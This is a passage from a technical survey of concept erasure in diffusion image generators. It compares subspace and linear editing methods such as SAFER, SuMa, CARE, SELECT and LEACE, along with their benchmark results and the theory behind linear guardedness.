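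For large models, nobody knows the true number of directions, so Skierś and colleagues instead compared the effect of ELROND's directions with that of random vectors of the same length, using a fast version of SDXL. On a measure of perceived difference, the found directions changed pictures of cats by 0.230 and random ones by 0.068. The ratio was also about three for monsters, cars, dogs and people. A random vector lies partly inside the subspace, which may explain part of its effect. With the 68 directions found for "person", about 18% of a random vector's length would lie inside.

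The number of components ranged from 65 for "dog" to 95 for "car". These counts depend on the researchers' threshold, which kept any component that explained more than about 0.12% of the variation. The components are not simply noise, because repeating the analysis on two separate sets of images produced subspaces that overlapped by 93%. Some components had no visible effect, so the number of meaningful attributes is probably lower.

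A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each gradient as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, gave much larger numbers. For "monster", the number of entries it used rose from 1,497 to 9,228 as the researchers enlarged the dictionary. The word's vector has only 2,048 dimensions, so the 9,228 entries can't all be independent directions.

All these counts measure variation within a concept. Moving along any of the gradients for "monster" produces a different monster, so the 74 components found for "monster" don't mean that an engineer would have to delete 74 directions to stop the model from drawing monsters.

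The number and shape of the directions also depend on the space in which researchers look for them. Skierś and colleagues moved along 700 straight lines between prompt embeddings in SDXL, such as from "Person" to "Old person", and converted the images into CLIP embeddings. The paths in CLIP's space were far from straight. The distance between a path's ends was 17% of its length, and the leading principal component explained 34% of the variation. They see this as a reason to avoid SliderSpace's approach of deriving directions from CLIP.

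Their results may show jitter more than smooth curvature. The average cosine similarity between consecutive steps was −0.47, so the path kept doubling back. Points scattered independently around a fixed position would average about −0.5, while a smooth curve would give positive values. Steps small enough to leave the picture almost unchanged could still move its CLIP embedding erratically.

### Building a subspace from reference images

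Evidence about presence has to come from experiments that delete directions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, developed a method called SAFER that starts with one direction and adds more. They model the text embedding of each prompt that mentions the concept as

e_i = α_i v + o_i + κ_i

where v is the concept's direction, α_i is its strength in the prompt, o_i represents the object in the picture and κ_i is everything else. For Monet's style and for aeroplanes, the leading component of a set of such embeddings explained far more of the variation than the next one. The researchers conclude that v dominates.

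That conclusion is too strong. The derivation drops the object terms because they are independent of each other, but independent terms still have variance. The leading component can also capture anything else the prompts share, such as the word "painting".

SAFER then replaces the concept's name with an embedding learned from a reference image, because a name may not capture everything about a style. It inserts the learned embedding into many prompts, takes the leading component u₁, and projects it out with I − u₁u₁ᵀ. For each further reference image, it computes a similarity score between that image and the original one. If the score is above a threshold, it finds a direction u_j for the new image in the same way and updates the projection:

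P ← P(I − u_j u_jᵀ)

Finally, it multiplies P into the cross-attention weights.

This procedure has two weaknesses. Removing overlapping directions one after another can bring back part of one already removed, as in the earlier two-direction example, and directions from paintings by the same artist probably do overlap. The similarity rule also rejects paintings that look very different from the starting one, although these would add the most to the subspace.

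Chen and colleagues tested the expansion on Monet. A direction based on his name removed the style when the prompt named him, but not when it referred to him indirectly. A direction learned from *Water Lilies* also worked on prompts about water lilies, but left traces of Monet's style in images based on *Impression, Sunrise*. Adding directions from other paintings removed those traces. The evidence is a set of example pictures and doesn't show that Monet's style has several dimensions. A direction learned from a single painting may be a poor estimate of the style because it also captures the painting's subject. Averaging the directions from several paintings and projecting out only that average would have been a useful control.

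Another of their experiments suggests that one direction can be enough. Projecting out the leading component for Van Gogh removed his style from the example images, while projecting out any of the later components alone left some of it.

The full SAFER method removed concepts well but had side effects. For Van Gogh, a score for similarity to real paintings fell from 0.89 to 0.30, but the score for other artists also fell, from 0.68 to 0.48. In a test on ten kinds of object, recognition of the erased object fell from 98.6% to 8.2%, and from 83.6% to 8.0% when the prompt used synonyms. MACE was slightly weaker on synonyms, at 10.5%, but recognition of the other objects stayed at 97.4%, compared with 91.1% for SAFER. On I2P prompts likely to produce nudity, SAFER left 22 detections out of 376 and MACE left 29. These comparisons test complete methods, so they can't show how much the extra directions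 contributed.

### Two directions or three

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) varied the number of directions more directly. They started with several learned embeddings that produced the same concept. Erasing one from the model also disabled the others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1. But in a recovery test, they found another embedding that still produced the concept, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4. They repeated this process to collect several embeddings per concept.

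The recovery test still succeeded in 85.32% of cases on average when they erased two of these embeddings together, but in only 3.21% when they erased three. They conclude that a concept is a subspace and that three embeddings are enough to cover it.

This is the most direct evidence that erasing a concept can require more than one direction. However, all but the first of the embeddings came from models that the researchers had already edited, and an edit can create new ways to generate a concept. After Nguyen and colleagues trained only the cross-attention weights, the recovery test produced an embedding that generated the concept in the edited model but not in the original, so that embedding can't be part of how the original model represented the concept.

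Their own method, SuMa, moves the target subspace into a nearby reference subspace instead of deleting it. It takes the reference embeddings from an early stage of learning, when an embedding for Grumpy Cat, a famous pet, still produces an ordinary cat. It then trains each key and value matrix W to minimise

‖Wu − P_V Wu‖²

for every target embedding u, where P_V projects onto the reference subspace for that layer. A similar term keeps the reference embeddings in place. SuMa also trains the noise estimate for the target to match the one for a more general concept, since the subspace term alone left the gap described above.

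The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model's FID was 17.0. STEREO, an earlier method, also erases several embeddings but pushes the model away from them.

| Type of concept | Recovered, original model | Recovered, SuMa | FID, SuMa | Recovered, STEREO | FID, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object subclasses | 84% | 12% | 18.3 | 5% | 27.3 |
| Celebrities | 91% | 9% | 17.9 | 2% | 26.3 |
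| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 5% | 17.2 | 0% | 28.0 |
| Characters and other individuals | 97% | 17% | 22.3 | 3% | 27.0 |

The comparison between two and three embeddings used STEREO's erasure procedure, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drop in recovery. But SuMa also kept recovery low and did much less damage in most categories, so damage is less likely to be the whole explanation.

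The recovery rate depends on the underlying erasure method as well as the number of directions. Across four concepts, it was between 7% and 18% when SuMa was built on ESD, which trains the noise estimate, and between 47% and 54% when SuMa was built on UCE, which edits only the cross-attention weights.

### Subspaces for many concepts at once

Some methods use subspaces for reasons mostly unrelated to how many dimensions any one concept has. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate the cross-attention weights by replacing W with PW, where P is an orthogonal matrix. This changes the directions of W's columns but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In an example with "cat", halving all the weights barely affected the picture, while rotating all the columns together by a small angle changed the animal. Rotating each column separately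 ruined the image.

To erase one concept, they look for a rotation that moves its vector onto a replacement's vector while leaving other text almost unchanged. They consider this effective for single concepts, but with many concepts the requirements for each one conflict. They therefore combine all the targets into one subspace and all the replacements into another, and look for a rotation that moves the target subspace into the replacement subspace.

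In a test that erased 100 celebrities, matching each vector separately left 7.59% of the erased celebrities' images recognisable, while the subspace version left 3.44%. Recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept was also higher with the subspace version, at 94.42% compared with 91.37%. Because this subspace combines 100 people, the improvement doesn't show that any one person occupies several directions. The edit rotates the vectors rather than deleting anything, so rotating them back would restore them. It works because later layers respond differently to the rotated vectors.

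*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, by Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a test of rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix. The method groups concepts under a parent, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and erases each group with one LoRA. To protect the parent, it builds one of the LoRA's two matrices from directions at right angles to the main text embeddings for "bird", then trains only the other matrix.

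The rank test concerns this fixed matrix, which the paper calls the orthogonal supertype concept matrix and which describes the protected directions around the parent. The "share kept" column shows how much of the matrix remains when the LoRA has only a few dimensions.

| Rank | Share kept | CLIP score for parent concepts | Erased concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.79% | 25.43 | 5.78% |
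| 3 | 98.01% | 26.10 | 5.72% |
| 5 | 98.53% | 26.21 | 5.83% |
| 7 | 98.75% | 26.18 | 6.67% |
| 9 | 98.85% | 26.20 | 6.66% |

The percentages describe a matrix used to protect "bird", so we can't conclude from them that one direction holds about 90% of a macaw. Raising the rank from one to three mainly improved images of the parent concepts and had almost no effect on the erasure. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse, adapters of rank one to eight gave nearly the same result.

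Tu and colleagues also erased 30 celebrities with a single LoRA of rank five in each edited layer, before merging it with the LoRAs for other groups. A classifier still recognised the erased celebrities in 7.5% of images. Suppressing all 30 people doesn't require distinguishing between them, which may take many dimensions.

### A theoretical argument from video

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, offer a mathematical reason to expect concepts to be low-dimensional. Their method removes concepts from video generators by changing the activations h only within a subspace of K dimensions:

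h′ = h + Rᵀ[g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh)]

R extracts the K coordinates, Ah + b gives their replacement values, and the gate g, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how far each coordinate moves toward its replacement. The gate depends on the video features, the denoising step and the prompt, so the edit can be strong where nudity is forming and absent elsewhere.

The argument assumes that the prompt enters the network only through cross-attention. If each attention head outputs vectors of length d_h, switching from one prompt to another can change its output in at most 2d_h dimensions. With H heads per layer and L layers, a linear approximation of the network limits the total change to 2·H·d_h·L dimensions. For one layer with 16 heads and d_h = 64, the limit is 2,048 dimensions, which Liao and colleagues compare with a hidden state of more than 10,000 dimensions.

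A limit of 2,048 directions is far more than a handful. In a standard transformer, the head dimensions add up to the width of the layer, so the limit is twice the number of available dimensions and doesn't constrain how many directions a concept can use. The limit also applies to any change of prompt, so it can't show that nudity is simpler than any other concept. Liao and colleagues describe the argument as motivation rather than a full account of how these models work.

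In their experiments on CogVideoX-2B, an open-weight video model, the share of videos with nudity on one set of prompts fell from 20.3% to 1.7%. Detection of erased objects fell from 83.8% to 1.4%, while detection of other objects fell only from 73.7% to 71.6%. An edit confined to a limited subspace can therefore be enough to suppress a concept. The gate contributes to the suppression, since in another video model 7.5% of videos still contained nudity with the full method, compared with 14.2% without the gate.

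### Real dimensions or poor estimates?

Projecting out extra directions can remove a concept more completely even if the concept has only one direction. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0, 0) and a noisy estimate of it is (1, 0.3, 0). Projecting out the estimate leaves about 29% of the true direction's length. A second noisy estimate, (1, 0, 0.3), is off by the same amount in a different direction. Projecting out the plane that contains both estimates leaves only 21%. A researcher could easily take this improvement as evidence that the concept is two-dimensional.

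A concept can also seem to have several dimensions because its direction differs between layers. If it has one direction in an early layer and another in a later one, researchers who pool activations from both will find two dimensions, although each layer has only one. Differences between denoising steps or word positions can add dimensions in the same way. SHIFT's weaker results with one direction averaged over all text positions fit this explanation.

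To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could test the unedited model one layer and one step at a time. They would estimate the leading directions from two separate sets of examples and check that the estimates agree. They would then project out one direction, then two, then three, and measure how much of the concept remained on new prompts, including implicit ones. Finally, they would repeat the test with more and more examples. The benefit of removing the second direction should shrink towards zero if that direction only corrects a poor estimate of the first, but some benefit should remain if the concept has a second dimension.

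The test would need a control, because projecting out more directions removes more information, whether or not it relates to the concept. Researchers could add directions for unrelated concepts and compare the results at the same level of collateral damage. To check for differences between layers, they could compare one direction per layer with a larger subspace shared by all layers. If the two worked equally well, the extra dimensions probably came from pooling layers whose directions differ.

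The existing experiments cover only parts of this test. ELROND's directions agreed across separate sets of images, but they describe variation within a concept. SuMa compared two directions with three, but found most of those directions in edited models.

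## Does linear removal take out the whole concept or only its most recognisable part?

Some linear edits remove much more than a concept's name, but they often change related concepts too. Researchers test for both by looking at images generated from prompts that describe the concept in other words and from prompts for similar concepts. They have to check the images because projecting out a direction always sets the activations' component along it to zero, even if the concept still appears in the picture.

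### Under-removal and over-removal

An edit can under-remove a concept, so that the model still draws it when a prompt describes it differently, or over-remove it, damaging related concepts that were meant to be kept. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko et al., 2025) illustrates both with a model edited to erase "cat", which may still draw Siamese cats yet have trouble drawing dogs.

A direction averaged from typical examples can miss part of a concept and also remove harmless content. Suppose two activations measure blood and gunfire. Of ten example pictures of violence, eight show bloodshed, at (1, 0), and two show gunfights, at (0, 1), so the average is (0.8, 0.2). Projecting out that direction reduces the blood activation by 94% in a picture of bloodshed, but reduces the gunfire activation by only 6% in a picture of a gunfight. It also reduces the blood activation by 94% in a harmless picture of a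 blood donation, which is at (1, 0) too.

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows example pictures in which SAFREE and TRCE suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. The paper's own method compares images made with and without the concept, sorts the differences between their CLIP embeddings into 16 clusters, and learns a text embedding for each cluster. During generation, it uses the embedding closest to the user's prompt as a negative prompt. On the violence prompts in I2P, a detector flagged 5.8% of the images made with this method, compared with 9.6% for SAFREE, 12.7% for AdaVD and 40.1% for the unmodified model. SAFREE therefore removed most of what the detector counts as violence, and the gap between it and the new method is smaller than the example pictures suggest.

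Raising the number of clusters from one to 16 removed sexual and shocking content more effectively, but the images matched their prompts less well. For narrower concepts, Cai and colleagues used only one embedding for a painter's style and two for a cartoon character.

Distance in embedding space is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, so extending an edit to everything near the concept doesn't solve the problem. Xue and colleagues found that the CLIP text embedding of "dog" is 0.42 from "cat" and 0.47 from "pig", but 0.53 from "service dog" and 0.54 from "guide dog". An edit broad enough to cover guide dogs would therefore also cover cats and pigs.

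### The same concept in other words

In the best-known example of under-removal, Chen and colleagues used SPM and MACE to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts containing "Van Gogh" no longer produced the style, but "Vincent Gogh" brought some of it back and "Starry Night" clearly produced it. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) independently reports the same result for SPM with the prompt "A painting of starry night". Chen and colleagues' own method, SAFER, removed the style in all three cases, though the evidence is a set of example pictures.

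SPM may have failed because "Starry Night" shares no words with "Van Gogh", so its gate kept the adapter at low strength. The failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the adapter learned too narrow a version of the style.

In Chen and colleagues' test on objects, erasing a name was sometimes much less effective for its synonyms. After UCE erased "automobile", CLIP recognised a car in only 4.7% of images generated from that word but in 37.3% of images generated from three synonyms. With SAFER, the figures were 10.4% and 12.1%. However, when SAFER erased cats, recognition of the other nine classes fell from 98.6% to 86.4%, while MACE removed cats about as thoroughly and left the other classes at 98.9%.

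Gaintseva and colleagues tested indirect descriptions of removed characters. After removing Mickey Mouse, they used the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland". SPM and DoCo, which both need training, often still produced Mickey, but CASteer did not. Results were similar for the prompt "a yellow Pokemon" after they removed Pikachu.

People also judged which of two images contained less of Mickey, with 185 judgements for each type of prompt. When the prompt named Mickey, they chose CASteer's image in 58% of comparisons and SPM's in 5%, and judged that both methods had removed him completely in the other 37%. When the prompt only described him, CASteer's share rose to 84%, SPM's fell to 2%, and people judged that both had succeeded in only 14% of comparisons. The question favours aggressive edits, because an image with no mouse at all would also win.

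This result is evidence against the idea that linear methods only block names, because CASteer edits image features and can respond to Mickey even when the prompt doesn't name him. However, CASteer subtracts twice the concept's component, so the test doesn't show that plain projection would have worked as well.

### What removing Snoopy does to other characters

The standard test of over-removal is to erase Snoopy and check how much five other concepts change. Gaintseva and colleagues generated 800 images of each concept. In the table, the CLIP score measures how much of Snoopy remains (it was 78.5 before removal), and FID measures how far images of the other concepts moved from the original model's. Lower is better for both.

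| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey, FID | Spongebob, FID | Pikachu, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 48.3 | 121.0 | 104.7 | 68.3 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| SAFREE | 54.7 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 46.2 | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 31.1 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| CASteer, clipped | 48.5 | 89.6 | 81.4 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

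DoCo looks best on this test, since it removed Snoopy about as well as CASteer and changed the other characters much less. But every test prompt names Snoopy, so the test can't detect the weakness that the Disneyland prompt exposed in DoCo. CASteer's broader effect may partly explain why it handles indirect descriptions.

Every method for removing Snoopy changed images of Mickey more than images of dogs, even though Snoopy is a dog. The edits evidently affected features that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters. Mickey was still recognisable after CASteer, with his CLIP score falling only from 74.7 to 70.4, so a high FID here doesn't mean the character disappeared.

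Human judgments were similar. People found Snoopy in 44.4% of SPM's images, 3.3% of CASteer's and none from Receler, which trains small add-on modules. They also ranked the methods by how much of Mickey remained, placing SPM first, CASteer second and Receler last.

Gaintseva and colleagues also generated images from their directions alone to see what the directions contain. They replaced every cross-attention output with the stored steering vector, which removed all other information from the prompt. The vector for "hat" produced only women and girls in hats, and the one for "Snoopy" produced a boy with Snoopy. An edit along these directions could therefore affect more than the hat or the dog.

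Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate a concept from what it shares with others. Their method, CARE, keeps AdaVD's edit to the cross-attention values but replaces the concept's value vector t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the M rows of B are value vectors for concepts to keep, I is the identity matrix and γ sets how strongly to protect them. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts also use.

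For example, let the first number in each vector stand for cartoon style and the second for features specific to Snoopy. Snoopy is (1, 1), and the only kept concept is (1, 0). Projecting out Snoopy's own direction turns the kept concept into (0.5, −0.5), so it loses half its cartoon style. With γ = 0.5, CARE's direction is proportional to (1, 3). Projecting this out turns the kept concept into (0.9, −0.3). It turns Snoopy into (0.6, −0.2), so he loses his specific features but keeps most of the cartoon style.

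In the Snoopy test, CARE removed slightly more of Snoopy than AdaVD did and changed all five other concepts less. The difference was larger for celebrities. In a small trial that erased Bruce Lee, AdaVD's direction gave a CLIP score of 18.95 for him and an FID of 11.72 for Tom Cruise. CARE improved these to 17.19 and 6.53. Both methods used the same layer and form of edit, so some of AdaVD's damage to other concepts must have come from its choice of direction. Upman and colleagues named the target in these tests, so their results don't show whether CARE also reduces under-removal.

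The correction can also protect too much. With γ at 0.1 or below, Bruce Lee's score stayed at about 30, close to the original model's. Removal also weakened when the kept concepts were too similar to him, because the protected directions then included part of his own. Some concepts were harder to separate. When erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE removed less of Mickey than AdaVD did.

### Scoring both errors together

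*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most benchmarks focus on how strongly a method erases a concept and provide little information about similar concepts that should survive. Xue and colleagues built a dataset to measure both. It covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. For each one, a language model listed 15 coreferring concepts, which should disappear along with the target, and 15 related concepts, which should stay. The coreferring concepts include synonyms, indirect descriptions such as "Disney's iconic mascot", and subtypes such as Chihuahuas for "dog". The related concepts are similar to the target, such as cats and pigs for "dog", because unrelated ones such as aeroplanes would make the test too easy.

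CRCE adds two lists of concepts to ESD's training objective. It trains concepts that corefer with the erased name towards the same target as that name, and penalises changes to related concepts. A language model rates the certainty that each item belongs on its list, and items with lower ratings count for less.

A multimodal language model then judged whether each image showed the concept in question. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for objects, based on list items not used to train CRCE. RealEra erases random neighbours of the target in embedding space, and Xue and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description.

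| Method | Erased name (lower is better) | Other descriptions (lower is better) | Related concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| UCE | 1.3% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| SPM | 36.0% | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| RealEra | 48.9% | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

ESD's results show that testing only with the object's name is misleading. ESD nearly eliminated the object when the prompt named it, but the object still appeared in 40% of images made from other descriptions. UCE removed the object in both cases but also wiped out most of the related concepts. CRCE kept the related concepts almost intact but removed the target less completely than MACE, so the choice between CRCE and MACE depends on whether incomplete removal or damage to related concepts matters more.

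SPM's result conflicts with the Snoopy test, where SPM barely changed other concepts. Xue and colleagues report that SPM's scenes turned into texture, which suggests that their setup damaged the model generally. The celebrity results are also less informative about under-removal, because the original model drew the right person from only 18% of the indirect descriptions, which left little to remove.

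CRCE's lists of extra concepts made a difference. A version that kept the training objective but drew the extra concepts at random from around the target in embedding space still produced the objects in 62.4% of images generated from other descriptions.

### Using siblings to set the boundary

Many weight edits redirect the unwanted concept to a replacement, and the choice of replacement affects both errors. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the best replacements are closely related to the unwanted concept but not synonyms for it.

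*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five types of replacement concept on ten target concepts, using the same editing method and settings each time. Replacements that overlapped with the target removed the least of it. Unrelated replacements removed more but did the most damage to other concepts. Siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, gave the best balance. A sibling of a corgi, for example, is another breed of dog. In a related test, removing the target damaged neighbouring concepts much more than randomly chosen ones.

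SELECT automates the choice of replacement. A language model proposes siblings, and the program discards those that strongly evoke words associated with the target. For "blood", these words include "wound" and "stain", which may still lead an edited model to draw red stains when they appear in a prompt. The program then ranks the rest by how naturally they fit into prompts written for the target. The best one becomes the replacement, and the next few go on a list of concepts to protect.

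Zhang and colleagues tested this by using SPEED, a closed-form weight edit, to remove nine concepts, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each kind of concept after the edit, averaged over the nine targets.

| Replacement | Target | Synonyms and variants | Neighbours | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
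| General word, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Redirecting "cat" to a general word left cats in 92% of images, while SELECT left none. SPEED can evidently remove much more than it did with its usual replacements, so its earlier failures don't show that a closed-form edit is unable to remove cats. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the replacement and how much from the protected list, because SELECT changes both.

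The gains were smaller with a stronger editing method. In a test on celebrities, SELECT lowered recognition of the erased people from 24.2% to 12.7% with SPEED, but only from 2.5% to 1.6% with MACE. With MACE, SELECT also slightly reduced recognition of the people meant to be kept, and the combined score for removal and preservation fell from 87.3 to 86.3.

### Direction, estimate or layer?

Erased concepts can also return when someone deliberately tries to recover them. But we can't tell why the removal failed just from seeing a concept return, whether in such a test or in response to an ordinary description.

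If Mickey reappears after removal when the prompt is "a mouse from Disneyland", the model may not represent him with a single direction, or the researchers may have estimated that direction badly because all their prompts used his name. The direction may also be right for the edited layer, but other layers may still carry information about him to the picture.

There is some evidence that both the estimated direction and the layers matter. CARE improved on AdaVD by changing only the direction. To study the layers, Zhang and colleagues copied cross-attention layers from an edited model into the original model, one at a time, and measured how much each weakened the concept. A few layers accounted for most of the effect for celebrities, but the effect was more spread out for objects and artistic styles. Within each category, concepts whose effects were more spread out tended to be harder to suppress.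 This is only a correlation, and the measurements show where the edit acted, which may differ from where the original model stores the concept.

Distinguishing the three explanations requires examining the network's activations as well as the image. Researchers could train new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the edited layer's activations, using prompts that describe Mickey without naming him. If a linear classifier can still detect him, the edit missed a direction or estimated it badly. If only a nonlinear classifier can, the layer still encodes him, but nonlinearly. If neither can and Mickey still appears in the image, the information about him probably came through another layer.

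## Do the guarantees of linear concept erasure theory hold for image generation?

Research on linear concept erasure has proved exactly when a linear classifier can't detect a concept in a set of vectors, and has produced a formula for editing the vectors so that it can't. The theory grew out of attempts to remove gender and race from text representations. Its theorems also hold for an image generator's activations, but they cover only linear classifiers whose only input is the edited vectors. The rest of a denoising network isn't limited in these ways, so the concept can still appear in the picture even when a layer satisfies the theorem.

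### From many projections to one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to detect the concept, then project every vector onto the directions at right angles to the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives every vector the same score. They repeat both steps on the projected vectors until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

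"Null It Out" tested INLP on vectors for words with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, but removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs, such as "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. Image methods that estimate a direction from a few obvious prompts may also leave much of the concept in place.

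Most of INLP's rounds turned out to be unnecessary. Projecting out a classifier's weights can leave a difference between the class averages, which the next classifier can then use. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference between the two averages. This single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

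Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated the search for a direction as a game between a classifier θ and a projection P:

min_θ max_P Σ ℓ(y_n, θ·Px_n)

Here x_n is a vector, y_n says whether it has the concept, and ℓ is the classifier's loss. The classifier is trained to lower the loss and the projection to raise it. The set of projections is hard to search, so R-LACE searches a larger set that includes mixtures of projections and converts the result back into a projection.

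One experiment applied R-LACE to vectors that a language model had produced from short biographies. Removing one direction lowered the accuracy of gender classifiers from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. INLP needed to remove about 100 directions to do this. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.1% to 71.9% with INLP and to 78.9% with R-LACE.

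### The equal-averages theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one direction can be enough. They call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor b + Wx can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This has to hold for every convex loss function, a class that includes squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. They proved that a set of vectors X linearly guards a concept Z if and only if every class has the same average vector:

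E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class j

An equivalent condition is that every activation has zero covariance with the class labels.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average vector. If all the classes have the same average vector, the predictor can't do better than a constant predictor. If the averages differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to a constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy loss.

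Two classes, such as "glasses" and "no glasses", have only one difference between their averages, so deleting one direction is enough to remove it. With k classes, deleting at most k − 1 directions is enough. To remove 18 parts of speech from a language model's activations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 without fully removing them. The one-direction result holds however many ways glasses can vary, so it doesn't show whether a concept occupies a subspace.

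Many linear edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average, as measured by squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens them, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. P keeps only the part that lies along the concept's direction in the whitened space, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

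r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE thus measures the concept by weighting the activations with Σ⁻¹δ, as a standard linear classifier would, but subtracts along δ, the difference of means.

Suppose the activation x₁ is a picture's brightness, either 1 or −1, and x₂ is the brightness plus 1 if the concept is present or minus 1 if it is absent. Pictures with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and those without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2), so the class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Ordinary projection makes the averages equal by setting x₂ to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE also makes them equal, but it sets x₂ equal to x₁, which halves the mean squared change to 1 and keeps the information about brightness in x₂.

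The LEACE guarantee doesn't carry over to CARE, which also uses an inverse matrix but builds it from the concepts to keep.

### Two versions of one concept

Suppose half of a set of pictures are neutral, with activations at (0, 0). The other half contain the concept in two equally common versions, with activations at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The class averages are (0, 0) and (3, 0), so removing the first coordinate, x₁, makes them equal. The neutral pictures stay at (0, 0), and the two versions move to (0, 1) and (0, −1).

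Consider a linear predictor b + w·x₂ that should give 1 for the concept and 0 for neutral pictures. Its expected squared error is

½b² + ½(1 − b)² + ½w²

Any nonzero slope w increases the error because it worsens the prediction for one version more than it improves the prediction for the other. The best choice is therefore a constant guess, with w = 0 and b = ½.

The guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy. The rule "x₂ is greater than 0.5" also draws a linear boundary, and it classifies all the neutral pictures and one of the two versions correctly. It is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. The edited vectors thus satisfy the LEACE definition of guardedness but not the one in *Null It Out*, which is based on accuracy. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the constant guess has the lowest loss.

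The nonlinear rule "x₂ is not zero" is always right. A neural network can compute it with only two simple units, since max(x₂, 0) + max(−x₂, 0) is the absolute value of x₂.

Real representations also keep this kind of information. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to guessing, a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender of words with 85.0% accuracy, and after R-LACE it did so with over 90% accuracy. A nonlinear support vector machine also exceeded 90% after R-LACE but failed after INLP, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that the information is gone.

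Even a linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, can recover a guarded concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane. The concept is present in the upper right and lower left clusters and absent in the other two. If the clusters are equally common and equally far from the centre, the points with the concept have the same average as the points without it. But a classifier trained to predict a point's quadrant always reveals whether the concept is present.

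"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that, under certain assumptions, a log-linear classifier with only two possible outputs can't recover the erased concept. A denoising network is much less restricted, because its attention layers use softmax and it outputs 16,384 numbers at each step for a typical latent.

### Combining the edited vector with the prompt

A linear reader can also recover the concept if it has another source of information. Suppose an edit has left one activation, x, with these values:

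| | Beach | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 1 | −1 |
| No sunglasses | 2 | 0 |

Suppose also that 75% of the pictures with sunglasses are set on a beach, compared with 25% of those without. The average of x is then 0.5 in both classes, so x linearly guards sunglasses. But if B is 1 for a beach and 0 for an office, 2B − x equals 1 for every picture with sunglasses and 0 for every picture without. A later layer could get B from the prompt through cross-attention, or from image features that bypass the edit through a skip connection.

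He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for two statistically associated labels, such as setting and sunglasses. An edit can't guard sunglasses both across all the pictures and within each setting unless it also removes all linear information about the setting.

One study tested LEACE on vectors from four image encoders, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. After the edit, one attribute was still detectable among faces that shared the other. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the test results within these groups differed from the results across all faces. These encoders analyse images rather than generate them, but the problem should be at least as serious in an image generator, because the network receives the prompt at every step.

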